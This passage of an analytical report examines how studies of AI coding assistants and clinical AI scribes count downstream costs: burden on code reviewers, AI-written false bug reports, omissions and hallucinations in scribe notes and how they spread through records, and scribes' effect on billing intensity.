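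Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that figure, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files. Repeating the calculation for each later stage gives 1.30 times as many commits, 1.19 times as many pull requests, 1.13 times as many projects and 1.09 times as many releases. The measured figure for releases is 1.10. Even if an assistant produced unlimited code, the number of files would rise by at most 59% under the formula.

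The researchers chose the two numbers to reproduce this pattern, so the close fit is less impressive than it looks. The pattern could also have other causes. AI may write wordier code, which would inflate the line count, though Demirer and colleagues point out that the gains also shrink between commits and releases. People may also be putting more into each release, which a count of releases would miss because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with a single small repair.

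Even if human attention is the main constraint, a bottleneck is different from extra correction work. If a reviewer can check ten changes a week and an assistant lets the team write twenty flawless ones, the bottleneck keeps the team from gaining anything from the other ten, but the reviewer works the same hours as before. If the team still writes ten changes but each contains mistakes that take the reviewer an extra half hour to sort out, the reviewer loses five hours a week to corrections.

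A bottleneck limits how much the team gains from the time a programmer saves. Correcting the programmer's code is a different problem because it takes up someone else's time. Demirer and colleagues measured how much came out of each stage, but not how long reviewers worked or how many faults they found. Their results would therefore look much the same whether other people spent no time on corrections or a substantial amount.

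### More apps, but no more use

The researchers also checked whether the extra software reached the public. Apple's App Store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The monthly number of new apps in Google's Play Store had been falling for years, but it recovered from about 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000 by mid-2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000.

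Demirer and colleagues totaled the use that each month's new apps attracted in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads on the other two. Total use stayed flat or fell in all three stores. A larger share of new apps attracted almost no users. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be worse, since writing an app is only part of making one that people want. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but go unnoticed, because people have limited time and search pages have limited space near the top. The researchers cannot tell these explanations apart.

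Flat use of new apps is also weak evidence about software as a whole. The totals leave out software that firms build for their own staff and improvements to existing apps, which presumably take up much of an established company's effort. An app written for a family can succeed with four users but would count as a failure by this measure. An app that nobody downloads disappoints its maker but hardly harms anyone else.

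### The people who review the extra code

There is more direct evidence of a burden on colleagues from the earliest version of Copilot. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied open-source projects owned by Microsoft around June 2021, when GitHub released a preview of the tool that officially supported only some programming languages. They compared projects and contributors using those languages with others, before and after the release.

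Less active contributors submitted more code. The most experienced contributors, whom open-source projects trust to check everyone else's work, reviewed 6.5% more code and made 19% fewer commits of their own. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more revision before they met a project's standards. This kind of interference between developers could have distorted the company trials of Copilot.

Of these figures, the 2.4% probably comes closest to measuring the extra work of correcting code, and it is small. Most of the additional reviewing seems to come from having more code to review, and some of that code was presumably worth having. The 19% drop is harder to explain. If commits and reviews each take a constant amount of time, 6.5% more reviewing could displace 19% of coding only for someone who already spent about three times as long reviewing as coding. Some maintainers may do that, but reviews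 may also have become more demanding, or these people may have written less code for reasons unrelated to Copilot. The researchers inferred exposure to Copilot from programming languages, and the tool is now five years old.

### Reports of flaws that are not there

Volunteers also have to deal with AI output other than code. Many software projects run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. In January 2026, the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet, ended its bounty. Xu and colleagues attribute the decision to a large number of AI-generated reports that took up reviewers' attention and led to few useful findings.

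AI-written reports of software flaws fit the definition of a downstream correction cost better than most of the evidence about code. The sender can produce a plausible report in minutes and loses almost nothing if it is wrong. A volunteer then has to read it, try to reproduce the flaw and work out whether the danger is real. Volunteers can't safely discard reports unread, because any of them may be genuine. A trial that measured the AI tool by reports written per hour would count every false alarm as output.

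Ending curl's bounty removes the payment for careful reports as well as careless ones, so a researcher who would have looked for a real flaw may now spend the time elsewhere. The decision shows that the burden became heavy enough for one well-known project to change its rules, but it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### Security flaws and the people who use the software

A flaw in AI-assisted code hurts a user only if it survives review and reaches a release, and an attacker then exploits it. Research provides much stronger evidence on whether the flaw exists than on what happens afterwards.

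Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks in security, correctness and ease of maintenance. Results varied with how the request was worded, how the task was defined and how experienced the programmer was. A paper by He and colleagues likewise describes earlier experiments as divided on whether people write more or less secure code with AI.

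Passing tests is poor evidence of security. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), whose work Xu and colleagues cite, found that AI-generated code can pass its functional tests and still contain hidden weaknesses. For example, a test usually checks that a login page admits the right person, but may never check whether an unusual input lets in someone else. Careful review could catch these weaknesses, but Gəruslu and colleagues quote an industry report in which 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code and fewer than half consistently checked it.

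Programs reuse each other's parts, so a single weakness can affect many of them. Paramitha and Massacci (2023), cited by Xu and colleagues, studied 600 leading Python packages and found that a weakness in one package can spread to others that depend on it. People who use the affected programs may not know that the original package exists, let alone how it was written.

To quantify the harm from AI, researchers would have to know which flaws came from an assistant, how many a person would have introduced anyway, and what users lost because of those flaws. The studies here do not supply all three. Borg and colleagues left security out of their experiment, while He and colleagues counted security warnings together with other kinds. The expected harm to users could be serious even if the average piece of code became slightly safer, because a few flaws in widely used software can account for most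 of the losses.

### When AI finds the faults

AI assistants can also remove problems that someone else would have had to deal with. The recipe application in the experiment by Borg and colleagues contained one badly structured search function. Of the participants using AI, 72% cleaned it up, compared with 46% of those working without AI. But the AI users were also more likely to introduce duplicated code (23% against 11%). Borg and colleagues also describe a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) found fewer bugs in code that programmers wrote with Copilot.

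Projects can also use AI to review code. In February 2025 GitHub introduced a Copilot reviewer that comments on pull requests and flags possible bugs and security weaknesses, while a person still decides whether to accept the change. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared open-source projects as they adopted it. Reviews of pull requests from human contributors became faster, but the number of pull requests rose sharply at first, and so did the maintainers' workload.

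Over time, people submitted fewer pull requests while automated accounts submitted more, and the automated accounts' pull requests took longer to review and merge. Only 13 of the 119 automated accounts were AI agents, and most of the 119 follow fixed rules, such as updating a component on schedule, so the delay shouldn't be attributed to AI-written code.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer made reviewing more efficient but still added to the maintenance burden. Both can be true, because if each review takes 20% less time but 30% more pull requests arrive, total review time rises by 4%. Whether the project is worse off depends on what the extra pull requests contain and how many real faults the AI reviewer catches. Users benefit when it catches a flaw before release, though they will probably never know about it.

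## How do trials of clinical scribes count errors, and where do missed errors go?

Other people may rely on a doctor's clinical note for years. The next doctor reads it to learn what the patient complained of, a specialist receives it with a referral, and a billing office turns it into codes. An AI scribe drafts the note by transcribing the recorded conversation, identifying the speakers and having a language model summarise the transcript. The doctor then edits and signs the draft, which becomes part of the patient's record.

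Errors can enter at each step. An omission is relevant information from the visit that is missing from the draft, such as a symptom the patient mentioned. A hallucination is content that nothing in the visit supports, such as a diagnosis of diabetes in someone who doesn't have it.

### Asking doctors about errors

The UCLA trial timed note-writing with two scribes, DAX and Nabla, but relied on doctors to report errors. Doctors used a five-point scale to rate how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* reports averages of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, or roughly "occasionally". UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* adds that the most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong pronouns.

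"Occasionally" is hard to turn into a number. Doctors used a scribe in about 15,000 visits during the trial, so about 150 drafts had a significant inaccuracy if the word meant one draft in a hundred, and about 1,500 did if it meant one in ten. The ratings cover only the scribes' drafts, so they can't show whether the control group's own notes were better or worse.

The researchers also reported one mild adverse event in 15,000 visits. Even if they heard of every event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1 in 2,700. They could count only harm that somebody noticed and connected with a note before the two-month trial ended.

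The second analysis of this trial uses patient surveys. Its primary outcome is a score from 0 to 100, based on whether patients felt that the doctor explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time with them. In their protocol on the ISRCTN registry, the researchers say they know of no earlier study of scribes' real-world effect on patient-reported outcomes. UCLA Health had not posted results when it registered the analysis.

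Whatever the result, it will reveal little about errors, because a patient can feel that the doctor listened closely and never learn that the note left out half of what they discussed. The analysis will also tend to understate any effect, because it compares all visits to doctors who had a scribe with all visits to doctors who didn't, and those with a scribe used it in only about a third of visits. If a scribe raised the score by 3 points in the visits where doctors used it, the comparison would show about 1 point. The analysis also includes only visits in English, although speech recognition may work less well for people with other first languages.

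Other studies of patient experience give mixed results. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that in a network of emergency departments, 82.0% of patients gave the top score for listening when the clinician used a scribe, compared with 76.6% when the clinician did not. Patients whose clinician used a scribe were not significantly more likely to recommend the department. *Ambient scribe in general practice*, a before-and-after study, found that a scribe saved doctors 43 seconds of documentation per consultation but made no difference to patient experience.

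### The Wisconsin trial

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports the results of the staggered rollout with 66 participants at the University of Wisconsin. Questionnaires measured the two primary outcomes, burnout and professional fulfilment. Nine of the ten secondary outcomes concerned the practitioner, such as time spent on notes, control over the schedule and trust in AI. The tenth was whether patients had follow-up within two weeks.

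The trial lasted 24 weeks and covered more than 71,000 notes. According to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and documentation took about 22 fewer minutes per day. Fulfilment rose slightly, but the increase did not meet the trial's threshold for statistical significance.

The Wisconsin team also scored a random sample of 7,966 notes. A language model seems to have done the scoring, because Afshar and Baumann list an AI judge of documentation quality among the trial's tools and give text lengths in tokens, the units of text such models process. The notes averaged 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness, which covers major omissions, and 4.44 for accuracy.

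Those averages are good, but they can hide a small group of bad notes. Accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 0.93, which would fit, for example, a sample in which one note in twenty scored only 1 or 2. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that the time saving came "without loss of note quality". Afshar and Baumann give no matching scores for notes written without the scribe, so their averages cannot establish this.

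Professional coders also checked whether the billed diagnoses matched the notes, and the match was better when practitioners had used the scribe. The team invited 856 patients to an interview and spoke to 20, who described their clinicians as more attentive and the notes as easier to read. Both could be real benefits, although patients who agree to an interview may not be typical.

Afshar and Baumann also point out that the vendor of a commercial scribe can change the software at any time without notice, so in any trial the scribe may make different errors in week 15 than in week 2. The Wisconsin team tested its documentation and usage data for sudden shifts every two weeks. These tests can detect changes in things like the time people spend on notes, but those figures might not change at all if the scribe began leaving out more symptoms.

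In a newer trial, *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) had doctors use two scribes in random order. They concluded that one saved more time and satisfied doctors more, while both reduced burnout. A hospital choosing between the two would also want to know which one leaves more out of its notes.

### Time savings at five institutions

Telemetry from the record software allows much larger studies. In April 2026, Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, compared 1,809 clinicians who had access to a scribe with 6,772 who didn't, at five American academic health systems. For every eight hours of scheduled patient care, those with access spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. They also saw about one extra patient every two weeks, which brought in slightly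 more revenue.

Clinicians saved 16 minutes on writing but seem to have spent nearly 3 of them elsewhere in the record. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest several possible uses for that time, including checking notes for accuracy and answering patients' messages. Their data don't show which of these clinicians did, and the confidence intervals are wide enough that clinicians may have spent no extra time elsewhere in the record.

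The study did not measure errors in notes or what happened to patients. The scribe may also have affected clinicians who did not use it, because the study compared clinicians in the same departments, who may read each other's notes. The most reliable estimates cover only the first five months. At four of the five institutions, clinicians had chosen to use the scribe, so the results may not apply to clinicians who would need persuading.

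### A map of six rollouts

In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined which outcomes researchers measured in six prominent rollouts of scribes. She counted an outcome as systematically measured only if the researchers used a validated questionnaire, data from the record system or a structured check of the notes. In the table, "narrative" means whether the note preserves the patient's story, such as the order in which symptoms appeared. "Reasoning" covers effects on how clinicians think and learn, and "equity" covers differences between groups of patients, for example by language.

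| Outcome | Systematically measured | Impressions only | Not reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Clinician satisfaction | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Communication with patients | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Narrative | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Equity | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The pattern comes from six studies that Ekstrom selected as illustrations. No second reviewer checked her choices or classifications, and she cautions that an organisation may have measured an outcome without publishing it. She also writes that all six studies systematically measured time savings or satisfaction, but her table marks the University of Rochester study as having done neither.

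None of the six is a randomised trial. If Ekstrom had included the Wisconsin trial, its scoring of nearly 8,000 notes would probably have counted as a systematic measure of narrative. Her map also has no separate category for errors, so a study that found hallucinations in one in ten notes could look the same on it as a study that never checked for them.

### Reading the notes themselves

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked doctors at the University of California, Davis, to check their own drafts for errors. In the summer of 2024, 31 volunteers used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They marked each type of error they found and rated how much harm it could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

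| Type of error | Drafts affected | Rated 4 or 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias that could lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problems. In 19 drafts, or 5.3%, a doctor found at least one error rated 4 or 5. One draft included an incorrect instruction for a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain. Another left out a discussion of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be rated 4 or 5.

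These are error rates for drafts, and doctors can correct a draft before signing it. In the 960 notes for which Taylor and colleagues had editing data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unchanged. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial at an Australian hospital service, clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs without changes. Many drafts need no changes, so accepting one unedited isn't necessarily careless. To find out how many errors remained in signed notes, researchers would have to check whether doctors corrected the drafts that contained them.

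Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration compared notes that 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote from recordings of five staged primary care visits (University of Washington, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits, and the scribes' notes did particularly badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

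The largest gap was for a visit about back pain, where the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to the medical magazine Federal Practitioner. Some recordings were deliberately difficult. Two had speakers with non-English accents, one had background noise and one had people talking through masks. Real clinics also have accents, noise and masks, so a test with only clear recordings would have been too easy.

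The comparison is unfair to scribes in other ways. Raters scored the raw drafts, while in practice a clinician edits the draft before it goes into the record. The clinicians in the study also weren't writing in a busy clinic with the next patient waiting. Taylor Anderson, who led an earlier study of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that nobody had studied the quality of the edited notes. Her study found an average of three errors per case that could do moderate to severe harm.

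Ekstrom cites a meta-analysis of 23 studies in which AI-assisted notes were at least comparable in quality to notes people wrote by hand, though she warns that the underlying studies were generally weak. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a pilot by Morey and colleagues (2025) that compared an AI scribe with human scribes in an emergency department. Note quality was similar for adults but lower for children, and doctors spent longer in the notes section with the AI scribe (4.3 minutes against 1.8 for adult patients). A hospital that already employs human scribes could therefore lose time by switching to AI, even if the same software would help a doctor who types their own notes.

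### Why self-review misses omissions

A doctor can find a hallucination by checking whether each sentence in the draft is true, but to notice an omission, the doctor has to remember the visit independently of the draft. A well-written draft makes this harder because it seems complete.

Doctors' memory of a visit also fades before they do the review. In Taylor and colleagues' study, half of the reviews took place more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter more than 21 hours after. By then a doctor may have seen a dozen other patients.

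The error count also depends on how a study defines an error. Taylor and colleagues counted missing information as an omission only if the doctor would have included it without the scribe. This sensibly leaves out small talk, but it also leaves out any symptom the doctor didn't notice during the visit. If a patient mentions breathlessness while the doctor is looking at a knee, both the doctor and the scribe may miss it, and the review won't count it as an omission.

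The share of drafts in which reviewers report an omission is roughly the true share multiplied by the chance of noticing one. For example, if doctors noticed a hypothetical 60% of drafts with an omission, a reported 18% would mean a true share of 30%. Doctors may also overcount omissions by including details they would never have typed themselves. But they are probably less likely to notice an omission than a hallucination, so the true gap between the two is probably wider than the reported gap of 18% for omissions and 11.5% for hallucinations.

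Comparing the note with a recording would solve the memory problem, but some information never reaches the recording. A doctor may see a rash without describing it aloud, and patients may hold back. *AI Scribes* (Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, 2026) mentions a survey in which a meaningful share of patients said they might withhold sensitive information if a device were always listening. A note could therefore match the recording perfectly and still lack something the patient would have said if they weren't being recorded.

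Researchers can measure the chance that a doctor notices an error by planting errors themselves. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors each handled 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. The medical reference service epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the errors adequately.

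Only about a quarter to a third of the doctors dealt with a planted error properly. Doctors checking a scribe's note might do better because they remember the conversation. They might also do better with real patients than in a simulation, where nobody gets hurt. But the result is a strong reason not to assume that doctors will correct errors just because they have to approve the draft.

### Following a missing symptom

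Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should track errors after the doctor signs the note. Their example of something a scribe might omit is breathlessness. Suppose a patient comes in about a sore knee and mentions getting short of breath on the stairs, but the scribe's draft covers only the knee. The table traces the missing symptom through the record and gives the evidence for each link.

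| Link | What could happen | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visit to draft | The scribe leaves out the breathlessness | Direct: Taylor and colleagues found omissions in 18% of drafts |
| Draft to signed note | The doctor signs without adding it | Indirect: many drafts go unedited, and doctors missed planted errors in messages |
| Signed note to later notes | A colleague copies the old history into a new note | Indirect: copying spread errors in electronic records before scribes existed |
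| Note to referral | A specialist receives a letter that mentions only the knee | Conjecture |
| Note to orders | A later doctor sees no reason to order a heart or lung test | Conjecture |
| Note to AI summary | Software summarises the record without the symptom | Conjecture |

"Conjecture" marks a step that is plausible but that none of these studies observed a scribe causing. Most of the harm would have to come through the last three steps. The doctor who saw the patient heard about the breathlessness and can order a test that day, even if the draft leaves it out. The omission becomes dangerous when that doctor forgets, or when someone who wasn't in the room relies on the note.

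Sorin and Klang cite a 2017 review of copy and paste in electronic records, which is good evidence that clinicians reuse old text and copy its errors. But omissions and hallucinations probably spread differently. If a scribe invents diabetes, each copied note repeats the false diagnosis, and later doctors may treat it as established because it appears so often. A missing symptom, such as breathlessness, leaves no text to copy, and the patient may mention it again at the next visit, when it could be recorded. However, a patient who reads the note is more likely to spot an invented disease than a missing sentence.

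AI summaries of records could make an omission harder to recover, because the next doctor may read only the summary. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital doctors used AI to summarise patients' stays, and the researchers found a low potential for harm. But a summary can accurately reflect an incomplete note, and checking it against the record won't reveal a symptom that was never recorded.

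A rough calculation shows why a trial could miss all this. In Taylor and colleagues' sample, about 2% of drafts had an omission rated 4 or 5. Suppose that doctors fix half of these before signing, that one in 20 of the rest reaches a later clinician who has no other way to learn the missing fact, and that one in ten of those cases harms the patient. The result is one harmed patient per 20,000 notes:

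0.02 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00005

At this rate, the UCLA trial's roughly 15,000 scribed visits would produce fewer than one such case, and the trial would count it only if the harm appeared and somebody traced it before the trial ended. The University of Wisconsin's health system had used its scribe for 208,447 notes by January 2026, which would mean about ten harmed patients. Of the four figures behind this estimate, only the 2% comes from data. Doubling the other three would raise the Wisconsin estimate to about 80 patients, while it would be close to zero if later clinicians nearly always asked the patient again.

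### Errors that scribes may prevent

Those ten patients would count as extra harm from the scribe only if the doctors' own notes would have included the missing facts. Sorin and Klang were responding to the editorial by Coiera and Fraile-Navarro, who also want researchers to measure harm but point out that ordinary note-taking has its own dangers. Burnout and mental overload lead clinicians to make mistakes, and scribes may reduce both. A tired doctor writing up an afternoon's visits at 9 p.m. may also forget to record the breathlessness.

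This objection is strong because nearly all the evidence on error rates covers only AI scribes. If 18% of AI drafts have an omission and 25% of hurried human notes do, scribes make records more complete. Reddy and colleagues compared AI and human notes, but their clinicians could concentrate on a single recording.

The trials show that scribes reduce burnout, at least over a few months. But whether less burnout leads to fewer mistakes is nearly as uncertain as what happens when a symptom is missing from a note. Ekstrom notes that doctors with more burnout report making more errors. This could be because burnout causes errors, because making errors is distressing, or because both are common in badly run clinics. To support the claim that scribes prevent mistakes, a trial would have to count mistakes in both groups.

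Coiera and Fraile-Navarro also suggest that writing a note helps a doctor think. Summarising a visit means deciding what matters and what might explain it, and a doctor who only checks a draft may do less of this. They cite a study in which experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted assessments of patients before anaesthesia would make clinical decisions worse. Most drafts got positive ratings, and the editorial gives no comparable figure for assessments that doctors wrote themselves.

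Scribes may also change which facts enter the record. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, notes became longer and contained more examination findings and treatment plans, but fewer symptoms. A colleague taking over the patient's care might find the fuller plan useful. Some of the missing symptoms may have been trivial, but the count doesn't show whether the breathlessness was among them.

### The grid for scribes

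The audit grid lists note scores under "Colleagues" because other clinicians have to work from the notes. It labels an adverse event "Self-report only" if the event is counted only when someone reports it.

| Study | User | Colleagues | Patient | Outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCLA trial | Measured: note-writing time | Self-report only: doctors' ratings of inaccuracies | Self-report only: one mild adverse event | Not reported |
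| UCLA patient analysis, results not posted at registration | Not reported | Not reported | Self-report only: ratings of communication | Not reported |
| Wisconsin trial | Measured: documentation time. Self-report only: burnout | Measured: note quality | Measured: follow-up within two weeks. Self-report only: 20 interviews | Measured: match between billed diagnoses and notes |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | Measured: time, visits | Not reported | Not reported | Measured: estimated visit revenue |
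| Taylor and colleagues | Measured: share of words changed | Self-report only: errors in own drafts | Self-report only: doctors' ratings of possible harm | Not reported |
| Reddy and colleagues | Not reported | Measured: blind ratings of unedited drafts | Not reported | Not reported |

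## Do scribes raise the bills of insurers and patients?

American insurers generally pay a clinic more for a complicated visit than for a simple one. The clinic puts a billing code on each claim to show how complicated the visit was, and the doctor's note has to support that code. An AI scribe that records more of what happened can therefore raise the price of the visit, even if the doctor does nothing differently.

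A follow-up visit to a doctor's office is billed at one of five levels, coded 99211 to 99215. The level depends on either the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time spent. Suppose a patient comes in about high blood pressure, and the doctor also reviews their diabetes and changes a dose. That evening, the doctor writes a note that covers only the blood pressure, which supports level 3. A scribe's draft would have covered both conditions and the new dose, which supports level 4. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* uses $10 to $40 as an illustrative price difference between codes. If the difference is $25 and the patient pays 20% of the bill, the patient pays $5 more and the insurer pays $20 more.

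Hospitals have a similar incentive. Insurers usually pay a fixed amount per stay, based on the patient's diagnosis, and a complication or second illness on the claim can move the stay into a more expensive tier. Adding such diagnoses raises coding intensity, which is the average severity and complexity of the codes on medical claims. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) describes how vendors that used to sell scribes as a way to save doctors time now also sell them as a way to raise revenue.

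### Six health systems with no comparison group

Trilliant, a healthcare market intelligence company, analyzed insurance claims from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. The share of follow-up visits billed at the two highest levels rose at all six, by 7 to 12 percentage points. The rise was larger for new-patient visits, and one system billed 80.0% of them at the top two levels in 2024.

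The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this would have happened anyway, and much of it probably would have. An earlier Trilliant analysis found that the share of visits to doctors' offices billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023, but scribes became common only towards the end of that period. The billing rules also changed in 2021 to give more weight to the complexity of decisions and the length of the visit, and less to the patient's history and examination.

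Trilliant Health concludes that the rise probably reflects more thorough notes. Claims data can't establish this, because claims include billing codes but not what was said during the visit. Trilliant also considers fraud unlikely because it would require some kind of conspiracy among vendors or unrelated health systems. This argument is weak, since several vendors could each tune their software to favour higher codes without coordinating.

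### The insurers' $2.3 billion

Blue Health Intelligence is a data company owned by the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (a federation of American health insurers) and some of its member plans (BenefitsPRO, 2026). The owners save money if hospitals bill less. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, the company's researchers analysed hospital stays from April 2022 to March 2025 among people privately insured by participating Blue Cross plans (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026).

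In the tenth of hospitals where complex stays had increased most, the share of stays billed as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% elsewhere. But the researchers picked the first group for its rapid rise, so it was bound to show one. They inferred a role for AI from the timing and from vendors' announcements, without comparing hospitals that used AI with hospitals that didn't. The association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* does describe one hospital whose complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, against 0.9% at others in its state, but a single hospital is weak evidence.

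The researchers compared diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss in maternity patients with blood transfusions, a common treatment for it. The diagnosis can raise the payment for a hospital stay.

| Share of maternity stays | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals with a rapid rise: anaemia on the claim | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Hospitals with a rapid rise: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia on the claim | 7.9% | 8.2% |
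| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Wennberg and colleagues interpret this as more coding without more care. But the hospitals with the rapid rise started at about half the others' rate, so some of the increase may be anaemia they had previously failed to record. Mild anaemia may also need only iron tablets. Catching up doesn't explain why these hospitals ended well above the rest.

One Blue Cross plan also checked patients' charts at an outlier hospital system, where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays in two years. Fewer than one in five of the cases it audited met the clinical criteria. This is much better evidence of overbilling than claims alone, but the insurer chose an extreme case, and the audit doesn't show how the diagnosis got onto the claim. An AI scribe might have put it in the note, separate billing software might have found it in a laboratory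 result, or a person might have added it.

The $2.3 billion comes from *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing ...*, a press release from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association. The association estimates that AI-enabled coding may account for about $663 million of spending on hospital stays nationwide and $1.67 billion or more on outpatient care. The study by Wennberg and colleagues covers only inpatient stays and doesn't include a calculation of the outpatient figure, which is more than 70% of the total. The outpatient figure is the more relevant one for scribes, which are used mostly in outpatient clinics, but it has less published support than the inpatient figure.

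Even the inpatient method can't isolate AI's effect on spending. It compares actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level, so the difference includes the added cost of treating any patients who really were sicker.

In another estimate, from September 2026, the association put the added costs for its own plans at $942 million over two years (LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" in the increase, but she considered upcoding, or billing for more than the case justifies, the more likely explanation (Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

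### Doctors with and without scribes at UCSF

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) made a much better comparison. It compared 698 doctors who started using a scribe with 867 who did not, across 1.2 million outpatient visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) between January 2023 and April 2025. Like the Cursor study, it used difference-in-differences, and the two groups' billing had followed similar trends before adoption.

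Doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units a week (95% interval 0.86 to 2.75). Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, uses these units to price medical services. The doctors also saw 0.80 more patients a week (0.05 to 1.56), and insurers did not reject a larger share of their claims. At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra units are worth $3,044 per doctor per year.

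Extra visits may explain about half of that increase. UCSF describes the gains as 5.8% more units and 2.8% more visits, which implies that a typical visit is worth about 1.1 units. The extra visits would then account for roughly 0.9 of the 1.81 units, and higher billing per visit for the rest. The split is rough, because the true number of extra visits could be close to zero. Billing per visit may have risen because doctors provided more services or because they coded the same care at a higher level. Holmgren and colleagues leave that question open.

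Of the three datasets, this one comes closest to showing that scribes are the cause. Its main weakness is that doctors chose whether and when to start using a scribe, and those planning a busier year might have been keener to get one. It also covers only one health system. The researchers work for UCSF, which earns the extra revenue, and a private gift from Ken and Kathy Hao partly funded the work.

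The steady rate of rejected claims is weak evidence that the codes were right. Two Stanford doctors wrote in an editorial that scribes can raise revenue "without compromising billing integrity", according to *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs* in Becker's Physician Leadership. But an insurer can reject a claim only if it sees something wrong, and a fuller note makes a high code look better supported whether or not the visit justified it.

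### Unchanged care and under-billing

Caroline Pearson, who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Trang (2026) that hospitals and insurers at a closed meeting both thought scribes were clearly raising coding intensity. The American Hospital Association's public *Fact Sheet* (2026), by contrast, calls such claims unsubstantiated. It attributes higher coding to an ageing population, more chronic disease and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals, and notes that hospitals are legally required to code correctly.

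The main disagreement is over whether hospitals deserve the extra money. Insurers object to paying more for unchanged care. Hospitals and scribe vendors reply that busy doctors used to leave things out of their notes, so clinics billed for less care than they gave. Dai and colleagues agree that doctors commonly document too little. Trilliant adds that some doctors may have chosen lower billing codes because they feared accusations of fraud.

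For the patient with high blood pressure and diabetes, both descriptions are correct. The doctor always treated two conditions, but the clinic used to bill as if there were one, and the scribe raised the bill without changing the care. Showing that care stayed the same therefore doesn't refute the hospitals. The insurers' better argument is that if a fee of, say, $130 for a level 4 visit made sense when doctors claimed that level in 40% of visits, it may be too high once they claim it in 55%, even if every code is correct. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) also concludes that accurate coding can push up spending, and participants at the institute's workshop generally favoured lowering prices in response.

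The health economist Christopher Whaley told CNBC that many newly recorded diagnoses are legitimate but some don't affect the patient's care, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026).

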